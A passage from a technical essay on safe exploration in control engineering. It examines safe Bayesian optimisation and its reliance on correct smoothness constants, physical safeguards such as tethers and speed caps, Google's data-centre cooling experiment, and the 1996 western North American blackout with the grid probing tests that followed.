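| Theoretical $\beta$, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Theoretical $\beta$, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Theoretical $\beta$, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

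The paper's text emphasises a single function on which 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, which matches the worst of the 100 functions. The average of 4% is a fairer summary, but it is still poor for an algorithm meant to avoid unsafe tests altogether. With the norm set too low, the average is just within the 1% that the engineers would have allowed. But the guarantee should hold for whichever function they actually have, and on the worst one it failed in 13% of runs.

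Using the theoretical $\beta$ with the correct norm removed the violations. However, the researchers know of no way to derive a bound on the norm from what engineers normally know about a machine. Guessing high is safe but expensive. With the norm set to twice its true value, two thirds of the runs never started exploring. The correct norm isn't enough by itself either. When the kernel's length scale was four times too long, roughly a tenth of the runs were unsafe. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst function, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

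LoSBO leaves the norm out of the safety check. After measuring $y$ at setting $x$, it allows a new setting $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error, $L$ is the smoothness constant and $h$ is the safety limit. The Gaussian process only helps choose among the settings that pass, so a bad $\beta$ or kernel can waste tests but can't make them unsafe. If $L$ and $E$ are right, every test is safe with certainty.

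This is an improvement, because engineers have a much better idea of how fast a machine's response can change than of its norm. But the researchers calculated $L$ from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real machine. Their zero in the table shows that the rule works with the right constant. Estimating $L$ from experiments doesn't solve the problem, because those experiments would already have to be safe.

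In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a follow-up for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest getting $L$ from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations. Physical knowledge is a reasonable source, but if a simulation is inaccurate, a constant taken from it may be too.

### A smoothness constant at half its true value

Suppose the puck again starts 80 centimetres from the edge and must stop at least 10 centimetres short of it. The engineers use their simulator's friction of 0.2, which gives $L = 75$ centimetres per metre per second for speeds up to 1.47 metres per second. The real friction is 0.1, so $L$ should be 150.

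The first shove, at 0.5 metres per second, sends the puck 12.7 centimetres and leaves a clearance of 67.3. After subtracting 2 centimetres for measurement error, the rule allows speeds up to

$$0.5 + \frac{65.3 - 10}{75} \approx 1.24 \text{ metres per second.}$$

At that speed the puck slides 78 centimetres and stops 2 centimetres from the edge, well inside the forbidden margin. If the first measurement had been 2 centimetres too favourable, the rule would have allowed 1.26 metres per second and the puck would have gone over the edge. With the correct constant, the second shove would have been at 0.87 metres per second, and the puck would have stopped more than 40 centimetres from the edge.

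A larger starting clearance makes this kind of mistake worse, because the rule uses the whole clearance for its next step. If the assumed $L$ is half the true value, the next test can end up almost as far below the limit as the first was above it.

Here, the puck's first slide went twice as far as the 6.4 centimetres the simulator predicted, and any engineer who compared the two distances would have stopped. The comparison would not reveal the error if the friction were 0.2 for the first 30 centimetres and 0.05 beyond that, because somebody had waxed the far side of the table. The first slide would then match the simulator exactly, and the rule would allow a second shove at 1.32 metres per second, which would send the puck off the edge.

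### Replacing assumptions with measurements

One reply to the objection is to recalibrate the error band on real data. If a band that should contain 99% of new measurements contains only 90%, engineers can widen it until it contains 99%. For normally distributed errors, that means making it a little over 50% wider. Wendl and colleagues mention recalibration as a practical way to meet SOOPER's requirement. It works for the mixture of states that supplied the measurements, but the band may still be too narrow in other states. The error bands for the top-heavy robot running at a gain of 1 and the half-waxed table after a hundred slow shoves would pass any such check.

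Engineers can also certify the starting policy from its own runs. Tangri and Calliess allow this in Dejavu, using the same betting test as for later policies. The recordings come from the policy under test, so they need no reweighting. The test takes 15 episodes at a 2.5% chance of error, with the limit, bet size and costs from the earlier betting example.

This is the best of the replies, since it removes the simulator from the argument.

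The policy has to be run 15 times before anyone knows whether it is safe, and those runs cover only the states that the policy reaches by itself. SOOPER hands control to its fallback policy in states that the exploring policy has reached, and the fallback may never have visited them.

The remaining option is to widen the margins. Doubling $L$ would have saved the puck in the first example, but only because the error was at most a factor of two. Past deployments can provide some evidence that a margin is wide enough. If the true constant never exceeded twice the simulated one on 50 similar machines, the chance that it will on the next machine is below about 6%, at 95% confidence. Wide margins also reduce the information gathered, as in the runs that never started exploring.

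### Limits that need no learned model

Engineers can bound some kinds of harm without predicting what the robot will do. They still need assumptions about mass, energy and the strength of materials, but these are simple enough to check with a scale or a test weight.

A cap on speed limits the energy of a collision to $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, whatever the friction, but it doesn't limit how far the puck slides. Slow shoves also reveal little about friction. A cap on force protects whatever the arm touches, but if the arm may push with at most 5 newtons and a box doesn't move, the engineers learn only that moving it takes more than 5 newtons.

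Neither cap limits the energy of a fall. When the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram robot drops half a metre, it releases about 170 joules even with the motors off. Padding spreads the impact over a longer distance, which reduces the average force from about 34,000 newtons with half a centimetre of give to about 3,400 with 5 centimetres. Padding the floor changes the contact that the engineers may want to measure, which they can avoid by padding the robot instead, though this adds some mass.

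A tether can prevent the fall. While the rope is slack, it barely affects the data. Once it is taut, it carries part of the robot's weight, so the data no longer show how the robot moves unsupported. A raised rim around the puck's table has a similar effect. If a puck shoved at 1.4 metres per second hits a rim 80 centimetres away, the engineers learn only that the friction coefficient is below about 0.125, which may be all they need.

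Emergency stops also depend on the dynamics. Suppose a cart moves at 2 metres per second and its brakes engage after 0.2 seconds. With friction of 0.3 it needs 1.1 metres to stop, but with friction of 0.1 it needs 2.4. Engineers who clear 1.5 metres of floor are therefore assuming that friction is high enough for the cart to stop in that space. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method for assuming an emergency stop that can, in effect, stop time in any state. A real emergency stop cuts the power, which makes a walking robot fall over. It also ends the recording just as the robot starts to behave unexpectedly.

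Finally, engineers can enlarge the tests in stages and compare each result with a forecast from the previous one. If they raise the speed of a shove by 20%, the slide should grow by 44%, so a 10-centimetre slide should become about 14 centimetres. If it reaches 25, they should stop and find out why. The early stages reveal little about the friction, but they test the forecast while an error would do little damage. Staging limits the harm only if the response can't change abruptly from one stage to the next, so it works best inside a rim or on a tether.

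### Three hours in a data centre

Google engineers used limits of this kind to learn how to cool a large data centre. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) describe a server floor with many dozens of cooling units, each with a fan and a water valve. Each unit's existing controller kept the outgoing air a fixed amount warmer than the incoming water.

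The team had plenty of recordings from these controllers, but they were a poor guide to the dynamics. As with the balancing robot's fixed gain, a model could fit them by learning the rule that the controllers followed, without learning what the fans and valves did. The engineers therefore let every fan and valve wander at random. Every 30 seconds, each setting $u$ changed according to

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u_t + v_t)\big), \qquad v_t \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

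The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from the historical data. The cap $\Delta$ on each change protected the equipment from wear. For a site without such data, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a narrow range and gradually expanding it.

After three hours they fitted a linear model and used it to control the floor for about a day. They did the same with a model fitted to a week of ordinary recordings, and with one fitted to three hours of certainty-equivalent control, in which the controller always took the best action according to its current model. When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, the average cost in power and water was 110 with the exploration data, 118 with the week of recordings and 140 with the certainty-equivalent data.

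The gap between this model and the one trained on the week of recordings narrows when off-target periods are included, with costs of 115.9 and 116.6, although the model from the recordings also missed its targets more often. Each model ran for only one day, and the weather and server load varied. The gap to the model trained on the certainty-equivalent data is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Lazic and colleagues estimate that their approach could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs compared with the old controllers.

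The limits applied to each fan and valve separately, so they didn't strictly bound the temperature. The engineers learned from new combinations of familiar settings, and in principle every fan could have slowed down at once. That was very unlikely with dozens of independent random walks, and the step limit would have made the slowdown gradual. The method required a building that was already running safely, but no simulator.

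### The 1996 blackout and the tests that followed

Models of western North America's power grid were badly wrong about safety. The grid's generators can swing against each other over long distances. WECC (2013), the grid's coordinating body, describes a north–south swing in which generators in Canada and the Pacific Northwest oscillate against those in the Southwest. *Damping* measures how fast a swing dies out. At 8% damping, each swing is about 40% smaller than the one before. At zero damping the swings stay the same size, and at negative values they grow.

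On 10 August 1996, a heavily loaded power line in the Northwest sagged towards a tree and shut down. Five minutes later, generators at the McNary dam began to disconnect and the grid started to swing. Within about 75 seconds, the grid began to break into four pieces, cutting off 7.49 million customers. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated the same events with the standard planning model, which produced a stable, well-damped grid. The real grid's damping had started near zero and fallen to −7.6%, at which each swing is about 60% larger than the last.

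Much of the error was structural. The model left out the automatic controls that raised output at several dams, and it simplified the control of the Pacific DC Intertie, a high-voltage line from the Northwest to southern California. After Kosterev and colleagues fixed both problems, changed how the model represented motors and other loads, and made some further corrections, the model reproduced the blackout closely. But PNNL's *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* reports that another group matched the recordings about as well with different changes. The two groups disagreed about whether the DC line had made the swings worse.

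A real experiment that morning had also produced a reassuring result. At 10:52, operators briefly switched on a huge resistor at the Chief Joseph dam, and the response showed damping of 8.4%, well above the 4% that engineers considered dangerous. Nothing suggests that the measurement was wrong, but by mid-afternoon the grid had lost several lines and its dynamics had changed. When one of those lines was lost at 15:42, the response showed damping of only 3.5%. PNNL thinks better tools could have given operators about six minutes' warning. That warning would have come from ordinary disturbances rather than a deliberate test.

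The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's transmission network, has tested the grid every year since 1999. In one test, the resistor absorbs 1,400 megawatts for half a second. According to NASPI (2008), a grid-measurement group, the gentler test typically varies the power on the DC line by up to 20 megawatts in a pseudo-random pattern for 20 to 40 minutes at a time. *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests*, which covers tests in 2005 and 2006, reports that this roughly doubles the grid's natural noise. The gentler test gives precise information about the swings with negligible interference, and can replace the resistor for that purpose.

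The Bonneville Power Administration's *PDCI Probing and Chief Joseph Brake Test Plan* (2025) combines most of the procedural limits. Testing may begin only if the grid shows no oscillations and one of its two north–south swings, mode A, has measured damping above 9%. When the link to Alberta is out of service, the other swing, mode B, must have damping above 5% instead. Operators first apply 20 megawatts for 10 seconds in each direction, then run the pattern once for 100 seconds, then apply short waves at four frequencies. They run the pattern for 20 minutes and switch on the resistor only after these steps. They stop immediately if a disturbance occurs during probing.

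The 20-megawatt cap is a useful limit only because of the damping requirement. If a steady wave matches the frequency of a swing, the response builds up to about $1/(2\zeta)$ times what a slow change of the same size would cause, where $\zeta$ is the damping. That is about 6 times at 9% damping, but 50 times at 1%. The operators therefore rely on a recent measurement of the grid rather than on the planning model.

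The tests, along with better monitoring and analysis, have contributed to a much better picture of the grid. Trudnowski (2026), in *Thirty Years after 1996*, recalls that engineers at the time knew of two north–south swings, mostly worried about the wrong one, and didn't know about another centred on Colorado. But a 20-megawatt probe on a healthy grid can't reveal everything that mattered in 1996, because it never pushes the DC line's controls to their limits. By Kosterev and colleagues' account, the line began to feed the swings only after falling voltages had pushed the controls that far.

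A probe is also safer than a feedback controller, which changes the grid's damping. A probe's fixed pattern adds a disturbance but leaves the damping unchanged, as long as the grid's response is roughly proportional to the signal. Trudnowski describes a controller that engineers installed on the DC line in 1978 to damp one swing and eventually switched off because it destabilised others. Before testing a newer design in 2016, Wilches-Bernal, Pierre and colleagues ran simulations to look for unsafe behaviour. That was sensible, but if the simulator had overstated the damping, as the planning model did in 1996, a controller that was unsafe on the real grid could have passed.
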